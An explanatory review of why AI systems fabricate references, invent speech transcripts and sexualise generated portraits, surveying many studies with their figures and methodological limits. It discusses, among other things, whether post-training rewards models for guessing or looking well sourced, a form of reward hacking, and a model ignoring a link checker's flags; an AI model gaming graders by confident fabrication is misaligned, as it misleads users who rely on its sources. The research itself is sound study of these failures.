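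Suppose two chatbots each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions about paper titles. The first declines to answer the remaining 40, while the second guesses and gets four right by chance.

| | Declines when unsure | Always guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct titles | 60 | 64 |
| Wrong titles | 0 | 36 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with right-or-wrong grading | 60 | 64 |
| Score with 3 points off for a wrong answer | 60 | −44 |

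The last row uses the rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) If a chatbot's confidence in a title is 30%, guessing earns an average of 0.3 points under ordinary grading but 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points under the new rule, so it does better to decline. At 80% confidence, answering earns an average of 0.2 points under the new rule, so it should answer.

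Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They want to change how these benchmarks are scored, because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination can outweigh all the tests that reward guessing. A search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, since guessing still scores better than declining to answer when the search finds nothing.

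If this is right, a developer's own tests can make the problem worse. A company that chose between the two chatbots in the table by benchmark score would release the one that invents titles.

### Objections and a direct test

Some objections concern what counts as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of the theory defines a fact as whatever the source documents contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it stated anything not in Wikipedia, even if it was true. This is a minor problem for references, since a chatbot will rarely produce the title of a real paper by chance. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues for treating hallucination as a matter of degree instead of strictly dividing outputs into valid and wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that their categories are crude. Their theory treats a real paper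 cited with the wrong year and a wholly invented paper as equally wrong.

A more serious objection to missing knowledge as the explanation is that models sometimes err when they have the right answer available. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) found that in 16–47% of hallucinations by models trained to follow instructions, the model had given substantial probability to the correct answer. The share was higher in larger models.

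In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training rewards cause models to invent references. Naboulsi asked open models 900 questions at successive stages of their training. Some questions concerned well-known sources, some concerned real but obscure ones, and some had no correct source. A model that fabricates only because it cannot recall a source should behave much the same on the obscure and unanswerable questions, whereas a model that training has rewarded for looking well sourced should behave differently on the two. Before collecting data, Naboulsi predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply on the obscure questions.

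Fabrication rose steeply in every case, and the predicted pattern did not appear. For obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation went from 5% in base models to 57% after post-training. Most of the rise came in the first stage of post-training, which trained the models on example answers. The later, reward-based stages added less, which counts against the view that rewards cause fabrication.

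Naboulsi's base models seldom cited anything, so they had few chances to fabricate. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by requiring every model to return a set number of references in a fixed format. The base and instruction-trained versions of one model, Qwen3, then did about equally badly. The two studies suggest that post-training makes a model more likely to offer references but does little to improve its recall of them.

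The wording of a request also affects how often models fabricate. When Naboulsi asked post-trained models for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabrication rose from 34% to 74%. Asking for a longer answer, with no mention of sources, raised it only to about 45%. Schwartz's repeated requests for more cases therefore probably made invented ones more likely.

These findings don't refute Kalai and colleagues, since right-or-wrong grading rewards readiness to answer. But a model that has learned only to do as users ask would behave the same way. Naboulsi concludes that only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish between these explanations. The study covered only open models of moderate size, so its figures may not apply to the largest commercial chatbots.

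Differences between commercial models also suggest that how readily a model offers references affects how often it invents them. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same prompts, and the two with the lowest rates of hallucinated references also offered the fewest references.

### How a familiar name can lead to a wrong answer

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced part of how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decides whether to answer a question. They looked for *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a recognisable idea. One group of features leads the model to say that it can't answer. These are active by default in a chat, but features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially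 switched on the "known answer" features, the model assigned Batkin a sport.

However, a model can recognise a name without having the information needed to answer the question. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Asked about a less famous researcher, it declined to answer. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model also declined to answer the question about Karpathy. The paper was real, so this was a misattribution rather than a fabricated reference, but mistaking familiarity for knowledge could lead to either.

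This evidence comes from a few examples in one model, and the researchers often had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to change an answer. Activating the "unknown name" features was also not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) independently found similar signals. An earlier abstract of the paper reports that changing them could make a model refuse questions about people it recognised or invent details about people it did not.

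Chen and colleagues looked for the source of reference errors inside the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. For each part of a reference, such as the title or the author list, they identified between 30 and 224 neurons whose activity was associated with errors in that part. Quadrupling the activity of the title neurons cut the share of correct titles from 76% to 5%. Silencing those neurons instead raised it to 83%, while silencing randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 60%.

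The improvement amounts to only six or seven more correct titles, because each condition covered about 100 references. The drop to 5% is much larger, but Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so amplification may have disrupted the model's recall in general, although the output kept its correct format.

Naboulsi, and separately Chen and colleagues, also tried to detect errors from a model's internal activity with simple classifiers. Naboulsi's classifier learned to separate fabricated citations from real ones fairly well, but one trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues found that a classifier for wrong titles could not spot wrong authors. There may be no general signal of fabrication that a developer could monitor, so a detector for fabricated references would probably need training on references.

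### Why noise turns into "thanks for watching"

For speech recognition, the standard account is a formula from probability theory:

p(text | audio) ∝ p(audio | text) × p(text)

The left side is the probability of a transcript given the recording. It is proportional to how well the sound fits the transcript, multiplied by how common the transcript is in general.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) says that when the evidence from the sound is weak, "the prior takes over". The prior is p(text), what the model would expect without hearing anything. Suppose "thanks for watching" is 1,000 times as common in a tool's training transcripts as "turn the valve left". Someone then clearly says "turn the valve left", and the sound is a million times as likely under that sentence as under the other. The correct transcript is then 1,000 times as likely overall. If the recording contains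 only a fan, the sound fits both sentences equally badly, so only the difference in frequency counts and "thanks for watching" is 1,000 times as likely.

Whisper's decoder produces p(text | audio) directly, without calculating the two factors separately, so the formula is a way of interpreting its behaviour. It still fits the results of *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), in which Barański, Jasiński and colleagues gave Whisper about 300,000 recordings without speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of the texts Whisper invented. When the researchers cut the same recording to a different length, Whisper usually wrote something else, so the particular sound did not determine the words.

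The relevant frequencies are those in Whisper's training data, which include many video captions. Barański and colleagues compared the invented phrases with a separate model of English built from Wikipedia. In that model, "subtitles by the amara org community" was far less likely than "bye", but Whisper produced the two almost equally often.

The prior in this formula helps explain which words Whisper invents, but not why it writes any words for silence or fan noise. An empty transcript is also a candidate, and it fits such audio very well, so a good recogniser should choose it.

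One possible reason is that captions in the training data do not always match the sound. If a video ends with music while the caption reads "thanks for watching", the model learns to associate that kind of music with those words. Similar music can then mislead the model into writing them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) lists poor training data as one cause of Whisper's inventions, along with the model's design and ambiguous input.

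An experiment by Zolkepli counts against the simplest version of the theory, that Whisper invents phrases only because they were common in its training data. He retrained Whisper in 33 pairs of runs. Both runs in each pair included recordings of noise and music with empty transcripts, and one also included thousands of clips in which a synthetic voice spoke Whisper's stock phrases. If the theory were right, the added clips should have made Whisper invent more, because they made the phrases more common in training. Instead, Whisper wrote words over voice-free recordings less often with the clips in 31 of the 33 pairs. The clips probably helped the model learn what the phrases sound like, and so distinguish recordings that contain them from recordings that don't.

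Whisper may also contain information about silence that it fails to use. In *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) compared Whisper's internal activity on noise that produced invented text with its activity on noise that it correctly left blank. They removed a few of the main differences while the model was running. This raised the model's estimated probability that a recording contained no speech, and the average rate of invented transcripts fell from 31% to 2%.

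The result resembles Anthropic's finding in that a signal for "nothing to say" exists but sometimes fails to stop the model from writing. However, the same change made Whisper reject more real speech, so it may have made the model more reluctant to write in general and only partly better at telling speech from noise.

The probability account does not cover errors like the frog in the Utah police report, where the software may have transcribed the film correctly.

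### How a headshot generator fills in the body

A headshot service starts with a general image generator trained on a very large number of pictures, then trains it further on perhaps ten photographs of one person's face. Commercial services seldom publish their exact methods, but the usual process has four steps.

1. The service prepares the photographs, often by cropping them around the face.
2. It teaches the generator the face. One method, DreamBooth, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, links the face to a made-up word. The software adds noise to the selfies and adjusts the generator until it can remove that noise when the prompt contains the word. Other services leave the generator unchanged and use a second network to turn the face into a list of numbers, which guides each new picture.
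3. It adds a template. This may be a hidden prompt, such as "studio portrait of a woman in a blazer", or an example picture, like Remini's model images. The user's choice of gender can supply the word "woman" or "man".
4. The generator makes the picture. The selfies determine the face and the template determines the general style. The generator works out the rest, such as the neckline, the shape of the body and what is under the blazer, from pictures it saw in training.

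Full-length photographs of a clothed customer may not help much, because the service has to learn what stays the same between pictures, mainly the face, and ignore the clothes so that it can replace them. DreamBooth is also designed to preserve the original generator's tendencies. Training on only a few selfies can make a generator lose the ability to draw anyone else, so the method mixes in pictures that the original generator made for a plain word such as "woman". If those pictures tend to show low necklines, the personalised generator will keep that tendency.

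Suppose that 5% of the training pictures matching a given template and gender show a woman with nothing under her blazer. A generator that copied its training data faithfully would return about five such headshots in every hundred. The real figure could be higher because most diffusion services use *guidance*, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each step the software estimates the noise once with the prompt, ε(y), and once without it, ε(∅), and then uses

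ε(∅) + w × [ε(y) − ε(∅)]

With w = 1, this is the estimate made with the prompt. Services commonly set w well above 1 to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. If the generator associates a word in the template with bare skin, guidance can strengthen that association too.

This mechanism would explain Heikkilä's result with the male avatar filters: the face stayed the same, but the generator filled in the body from a different set of pictures. Experiments are needed to determine whether the training data contained enough sexualised pictures of women to cause the problem.

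### Does "filling gaps from training data" explain all three errors?

The idea that these systems draw on their training data fits all three errors, but it also fits correct output. A chatbot draws on its training data when it cites a real paper, and so does a headshot tool when it generates an ordinary shirt. To explain the errors, the idea would have to predict when they happen and how often.

One way to test this theory is to remove the usual filler from the training data and leave everything else unchanged. If someone deleted every "thanks for watching" from Whisper's training transcripts, retrained the model and played it fan noise, it would presumably stop writing that phrase. If it also invented text less often, the phrase's frequency in the training data would help explain the error. If it wrote "thank you" or "bye" just as often instead, that frequency would explain only the wording.

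The same test should give different results for the other two errors. Without open blazers and nudity in its training pictures, a headshot generator would still have to fill in the body, but it would be more likely to use a shirt. The error should become rarer, and gap-filling would be a real explanation. For references, removing some titles from the training data would only change which titles the chatbot invents. Any title it makes up is an error, so a theory needs to explain why the chatbot answers at all.

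Zolkepli made Whisper's stock phrases more common in training, and the model produced fewer inventions. Naboulsi changed the fabrication rate of already trained models by changing only the request. In both cases, something other than the frequency of the invented words in training affected how often the model invented them.

A chatbot can also say "I don't know", and a speech tool can return a blank transcript. A developer can test for this directly before release by asking the chatbot for papers that do not exist or giving the speech tool recordings without speech. A headshot generator has to produce something below the neck unless it crops the picture or a filter blocks the result. To test it, the developer has to generate many portraits of different people and check what they are wearing.

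## Experiments that ask chatbots for references

The most direct way to measure fabricated references is to ask a chatbot for sources and look up every one. Unlike the reported cases, this shows what share of the references are fabricated.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year college courses in the United States, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge. They gave every topic to both GPT-3.5, then the free version, and GPT-4, the paid one, and asked for at least five scholarly sources per paper. The 84 papers contained 636 references.

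Walters and Wilder checked the references by searching Google Scholar, library catalogues, medical databases and publishers' websites. They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched, even if the chatbot had given the wrong journal. Before classing an article as fabricated, they also looked through the journal issue where it should have appeared.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
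|---|---|---|
| References | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all types | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated books | 23% | 8% |
| Fabricated book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real references with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

The share of invented references was a third as high for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works per paper, so the number of invented works fell only from about 2.9 per paper to 1.8. GPT-4 did no better on book chapters, but this may be chance, since the two versions cited only 33 chapters between them. The chatbots attributed almost all the invented articles to real journals, and only one of the 84 generated papers included a warning that its bibliography did not represent actual sources.

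If each of GPT-3.5's references had an independent 55% chance of being invented, someone who asked for five and looked them up would have a 98% chance of finding at least one fabrication. At GPT-4's lower rate, the chance would be 63%. Inventions probably cluster in certain topics, which would lower both figures, but a developer that ran this test on a dozen topics would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

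### Well-studied and little-studied disorders

In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues at Deakin University in Australia tested whether GPT-4o invents more references on subjects with less published research (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). They chose depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with flaws they see in their appearance. For each disorder, they asked GPT-4o for one general review and one on digital treatments, each with at least 20 citations.

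The six reviews contained 176 references, of which 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. Of the 141 real references, 64 (45.4%) contained errors and 77 were correct. Some press coverage misreported these numbers. Tech.co's *Study*, for example, reported errors in 141 references, which is the total number of real ones.

| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real references without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
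| Depression | 68 | 4 (6%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Kalai and colleagues' theory predicts this pattern, because a model has seen fewer papers on the rarer subjects. But the 176 references are weaker evidence than they seem, because each disorder's rate comes from just two texts and the researchers ran each prompt only once. Their statistical tests treated the references as independent, although one bad list can change a disorder's rate a lot. The effect of specialisation was also inconsistent. For binge eating disorder, the specialised review had more fabrications than the general one (46% against 17%), while for body dysmorphic disorder it had fewer (24% against 32%).

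### Newer models without search

Newer models still invent references when they cannot search. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. The five models released in 2026 together fabricated references in 35.3% of responses and got every detail right in 31.8%.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it answered only about half the requests. It fabricated in about 10% of all responses, which works out to roughly 20% of those where it gave a reference. Only one other model ever declined. A user may well prefer a chatbot that declines, but a comparison that doesn't report the refusals makes Claude's recall look better than it was.

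Giving a model more time to reason also helps. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, once at a low reasoning setting and once at a high one. The high setting produced more references that the researchers could verify. The model had no search tool, so it must have recalled more papers or replaced doubtful titles with more familiar ones. GPT-5.5 is a generation older than GPT-6 Astra.

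A newer version of a model is not always more reliable. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, the share of fabricated references fell from 45% with OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini to 11% with GPT-5-mini, but rose from 49% to 57% between versions 3.5 and 4.5 of Anthropic's small model, Haiku. A developer that tested only the old version could not assume that the result applied to the new one.

### The effect of search

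One large comparison found that chatbots gave invalid references about as often with search and step-by-step reasoning as without them, even though search should reduce fabrication by letting them copy references from retrieved pages. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, with both features off or both on. On average, 52.7% of references were invalid with them off and 54.8% with them on. GPT-5's rate rose from 43% to 59%, while the rate for Baidu's ERNIE fell from 76% to 68%.

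This is weak evidence against search. Xu and colleagues used an intermediary service whose search setting differs from the one built into products such as ChatGPT. For nine of the 13 models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the setting often did very little. The researchers also switched on search and reasoning together, so they could not separate the two effects.

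Some tests of finished products have found much lower rates. In early 2026, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues asked ChatGPT 70 questions on orthopaedic treatment, five times each (*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 2026). Search was available, and ChatGPT decided when to use it. Of the 2,736 references, 7.1% were fabricated and 49.3% were correct in all seven details checked. The 7.1% may be slightly too high, because the researchers also counted studies as fabricated if they were missing from PubMed, a large database of medical papers. They did not run the questions with search off or record when ChatGPT searched, so they could not tell how much search contributed.

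Chatbots may also invent more references when asked for longer lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on heart medicine, found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh item. Nine were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers wanted 22 articles. Perhaps the chatbot ran out of papers it had found and made up the rest to reach the requested number.

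Other results are mixed. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence, a medical service, returned fabricated references, usually from its first answer. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs* (2025) reports that the problem also persists in economics. But in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave only perfect references. That was one project with about 40 references, and a chatbot that invents 5% of its references would still produce a list of 40 with no inventions about one time in eight.

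### Invented web addresses

Chatbots with search often cite web pages instead of formal references, and they can invent web addresses too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether cited addresses worked and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed a dead address as a page that had gone offline if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it did not. The archive is incomplete, so some of the addresses classed as invented may once have been real.

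By this test, the ten systems each invented 3–13% of the addresses they gave. The highest rate, 13.3%, came from Google's deep research agent, a tool that runs many searches and writes a long report. The agent is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which invented 4.8% of its addresses when used with ordinary search. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5%, so long reports do not inevitably contain many false links. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect its design.

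The researchers also wrote an 83-line link checker and let three models use it to correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Developers therefore have to test whether a model acts on the results of a check, as well as whether it can run one.

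### Real sources that do not support the claim

When asked for evidence, a chatbot without search may invent a paper whose title matches the claim. Search can replace this error with another, in which the chatbot cites a real paper on the same subject that doesn't support the claim. The second error is harder to spot because the link works and the title appears in databases. To find it, someone has to read the paper and compare it with the claim.

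Bernstein and colleagues did not check whether the cited studies were relevant, so they describe their figure of 49.3% fully correct references as an upper bound on reliability. According to Fortune (2025), a Columbia University test found that AI search tools sometimes invented links and sometimes cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles instead of the originals.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured a related shift from invented details to details taken from the wrong source in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. Publishing agents are AI programs that help write scientific papers, and BibTeX is a standard format that stores a reference in separate fields, such as author, year and page numbers. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each. All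 three models could search and nearly always did.

Because every request named a real paper, this experiment could not show how often the models would invent one. It showed what they did with a paper they only had to find. Only 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field, although 83.6% of individual fields were correct. The remaining fields had four types of error:

| Error | Meaning | Share of all fields | Share corrected with a database tool (GPT-5 and Claude only) |
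|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The model left out a detail | 10.1% | 49% |
| Partly correct | For example, a shortened title | 3.5% | 48% |
| Fabricated | The detail matches no source | 1.8% | 18% |
| Substituted | The detail belongs to another paper or version | 1.0% | 15% |

Omissions were far more common than inventions. Models rarely substituted a different paper entirely, and only 14 of the 1,372 entries with errors had three or more substituted fields. These figures cover bibliographic details, so they don't show how often a correctly cited paper fails to support a claim.

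Accuracy depended most on a paper's age and fame. The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026, even though they searched for nearly all of the newer papers. Rao and Callison-Burch think that models often find the right paper and then reconstruct its details from memory instead of copying them.

The database tool retrieves a publisher's own record of a paper. When GPT-5 and Claude could use it while searching, the share of fully correct entries rose from 46% to 69% for GPT-5 and from 53% to 70% for Claude. But the models also introduced errors into 4.8% of the fields that had been correct. In a second version, software fetched the record separately and each model then revised its original entry. This raised the share of fully correct entries across all three models from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into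 only 0.8% of correct fields.

In the second version, the software looked up each paper using the web address or identifier in the researchers' own records, whereas in the first version the models had to find it themselves. Part of the improvement may therefore come from starting with the right identifier, which a user might not have. A database can be used to correct the page numbers of a known paper, but it has no record of a paper that does not exist.

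### Why published rates differ so much

Published fabrication rates range from below 20% to above 90%, and the choice of model alone can account for most of that range. When Xu and colleagues gave every model the same requests, 14% of DeepSeek's references were invalid, compared with 95% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan.

The rate also varied by field, averaging 29% in computational linguistics and 80% in research on digital libraries across all 13 models. Walters and Wilder list earlier studies of ChatGPT with rates from 17% in one medical test to 94% in geography. The geography figure comes from only 18 references in five papers.

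Some prompts almost force a model to invent references. Xu and colleagues demanded an exact number of references and told the models not to return an empty list, apologise or add any explanation. If the prompt asked for more than six, a model that could name only six suitable papers was not allowed to stop there. By contrast, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* included 3,030 prompts that asked about a subject without requesting sources, and the models gave no formal references.

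In the same study, all ten models fabricated references more often when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. The study reports rates of 74% and 55% for the two wordings, which do not fit its lower overall rate, so only the direction of the difference is reliable. Xu and colleagues found that 28% of the references that models dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. Many of the 2025 papers would have appeared after the models' training data ended.

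Researchers disagree about what counts as fabricated. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) had models supply citations for passages of scientific text and looked for the titles in a publication database. It found 70.5% of GPT-5.1's titles. Of 100 unmatched titles that it checked more closely, 21 belonged to real papers the matching had missed, 51 were wrong titles for real papers, and 28 referred to papers that do not exist. Applied to all of GPT-5.1's references, these results give a fabrication rate of about 30% if every unmatched title counts, 23% if only wrong titles and nonexistent papers count, and 8% if only nonexistent papers count.

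Automated checks also make mistakes. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* rechecked 75 references that its software had classed as fabricated, and eight were real. Xu and colleagues checked 400 supposedly invalid references by hand and agreed with their software on 392. The software required a title to be at least 90% similar to a real one, so it could class a real paper as invalid if the title was badly misquoted. Generating more than 300,000 references cost them only about $800, which would not have deterred any large developer from running the same test before release.

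### Users who check

Researchers cannot predict from these experiments how many invented references end up in essays or legal briefs, because that depends on how many people use a chatbot's references without checking them. Suppose a chatbot gives two students the same 20 references, four of them invented. If one student's checks catch 95% of invented references, an average of 0.2 will remain, about 1% of the final list, while a student who checks nothing will keep all four.

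Xu and colleagues asked 94 researchers how they handle references. Of 75 who used AI tools, 58 said they always verified a reference that looked perfect, but 41.5% of all respondents admitted to copying BibTeX entries without checking them. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and they may have overstated how careful they are.

Opening a reference's DOI link, the permanent identifier of a published article, is a common check that also works badly. Linardon and colleagues found that 21 of the 33 DOIs GPT-4o gave with invented references led to real but unrelated articles. A user who saw a journal page could easily conclude that the reference was genuine.

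Asking a chatbot to confirm a reference, as Steven Schwartz did with *Varghese*, can be even less reliable. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and asked which were real. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Comparing the answers of several chatbots works better. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* found that 95.6% of the works cited by at least three models were real. But this check helps little with obscure papers, because several models are unlikely to name the same one even when it exists.

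## Experiments on sexualised output from image models

Researchers usually test image models for sexualised output by requesting pictures of women and men in the same way and comparing the results. Most published experiments use the model alone, without the templates and filters that an app adds.

### Completing a cropped portrait

One of the oldest experiments, and the one most like a headshot app, comes from *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020). The researchers tested Image GPT, an autoregressive model that continues a picture pixel by pixel, trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, mostly from the web. They took ten computer-generated faces, five female and five male in appearance, and cropped each portrait below the neck. They then had the model complete each one eight times.

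Of the 40 completions for female faces, 21 (52.5%) showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Of the 40 for male faces, three (7.5%) showed a bare chest or a low-cut top, and 17 (42.5%) showed a suit or other work clothes. The model received no text, so the wording of a prompt cannot explain the difference. The result fits the idea that a generator fills in the body from its training pictures.

Steed and Caliskan call the test a qualitative case study. It used only five faces of each sex, so one unusual face can change the result for its group by up to 20 percentage points. But the gap was large enough that a developer repeating the test with a few faces would probably have noticed it. The study came out two years before Lensa's avatars.

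### Photographs of professional women

Caliskan also worked on a larger study, *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which examined nine versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP does not produce images, but the image generator Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder.

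The researchers used Google to find 20 photographs each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives, and left out any that were suggestive. For each photograph w, they calculated

s(w) = average fit with sexual phrases − average fit with job titles

The sexual phrases included "person to kiss", and the job titles for executives included "manager". They then compared the two sexes:

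d = [average s for women − average s for men] / standard deviation of s over all the photographs

By convention, an effect size (d) of 0.8 or more is large. For executives, d was statistically significant in eight of the nine models and reached 1.20. It was significant in seven models for doctors and in three for scientists.

The value of d can be positive even when a model matches every photograph more closely to the job titles than to the sexual phrases. Suppose a woman's photograph scores 0.20 for the sexual phrases and 0.25 for the job titles, while a man's scores 0.15 and 0.27. Then s is −0.05 for the woman and −0.12 for the man, so d is positive. The test found a difference in association, and only generated pictures can show whether that difference affects what the people in them wear.

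Wolfe and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and with VQGAN-CLIP, which keeps adjusting a picture until CLIP rates it a good match for the prompt. The prompts gave only a sex and an age between 12 and 18, and the researchers made 100 pictures for each combination. An automatic detector then classed pictures as sexualised or not. For girls, the highest rate at any single age was 73% with VQGAN-CLIP and 42% with Stable Diffusion. For boys, the rate never exceeded 9% at any age. The researchers did not look at the pictures of minors and withheld the code that could produce them.

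Stable Diffusion has a built-in filter that replaces a suspect picture with a black one, and the researchers reported the pictures this filter caught as well as those the detector caught. A blocked picture is evidence of what the model tends to produce, but a user with the filter on would have seen only a black square.

### What the training pictures contain

Audits of training data have found plenty of material from which a model could learn these associations. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) examined LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web pictures. Its search tool returned pornography when they entered everyday words linked to women, including words for "aunt" and "grandmother".

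The search tool might have been at fault, so the researchers also directly counted the entries whose caption or web address contained any of seven words they considered sexual. These made up 34% of the 34,516 entries mentioning "Desi" (a word for South Asian people), 28% of the 37,769 mentioning "Latina" and 16% of the 16,766 mentioning "nun".

These percentages are rough. The seven words included "hot" and "adult", which have many innocent uses, and if the program matched strings of letters instead of whole words, "hot" would also have matched "photo". The audit gives no comparable figures for words linked to men. LAION's safety label marked 79% of the suspect "Desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as a sign that the label was unreliable, but an overly broad word list would produce the same pattern. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how much pornography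 the collection contained, though the search results are good evidence that it appeared under ordinary words.

They also found harmless pictures with sexual captions. A filter that checks only the picture would keep these, and a model trained on them could learn to connect sexual words with ordinary photographs.

Developers also select pictures for quality, which can change how often women appear. Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures that a scoring program had rated attractive. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found that pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to pass a high score threshold, while pictures whose captions mentioned men were less likely.

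The program did not favour nudity when Taylor and colleagues used it to score paintings. Only 3 of 1,923 nudes passed the same threshold, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. If the program treats photographs the same way, it would have given the model more pictures of women but not more naked ones.

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that patterns in the data carry over to the models. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, they used software to label the apparent gender of almost 200 million human figures across the collection. How often each gender appeared with particular caption words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. They measured this bias by checking which gender the models associated with different words. A similar study of sexual content would have to label what the people were wearing.

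### Flattering and unflattering prompts

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite. The picture agency Freepik had trained F-Lite on 80 million images labelled safe for work. Each prompt requested a full-length, realistic photograph of a man, a woman or a non-binary person with a flattering feature ("a straight nose"), an unflattering one ("a hooked nose") or a neutral one ("narrow lips"). None of the prompts asked for nudity, although a few of the flattering words, such as "alluring" and "voluptuous", can have sexual connotations.

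Sixty women aged 20 to 35 living in the UK rated 1,200 of the pictures on a scale from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). Three women rated each picture. About 56% of the ratings were 1, and 22% were 4 or higher. The study's summary describes this as 22% of images containing "explicit content", but a rater could give a 4 to a picture of someone in a revealing dress, so the figure doesn't measure how many images showed nudity.

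Dinkar and colleagues report that neutral prompts for women drew the lowest ratings for sexual content. Unflattering prompts for women scored 0.47 points higher on average, and the corresponding difference for men was 0.44. They conclude that the models sexualise features people consider ugly. Another possibility is that some words lead a model to show more of the body. Depicting someone as "flabby", for example, may require showing more skin than depicting someone with blue eyes.

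The direction of these differences is also uncertain. The study's tables give the difference between each pair of group averages, but not the order of subtraction or the averages themselves, which would settle the question. The researchers used a standard routine from the statistics package statsmodels that subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If the tables reproduce its output unchanged, the published interpretation is backwards, and neutral prompts led to higher ratings than unflattering ones. A reversal would also explain the study's odd finding that women generated from flattering prompts looked more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women generated from neutral ones.

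Whichever way the subtraction went, neutral prompts for women and for men received almost the same ratings, only 0.045 points apart.

### Have newer models improved?

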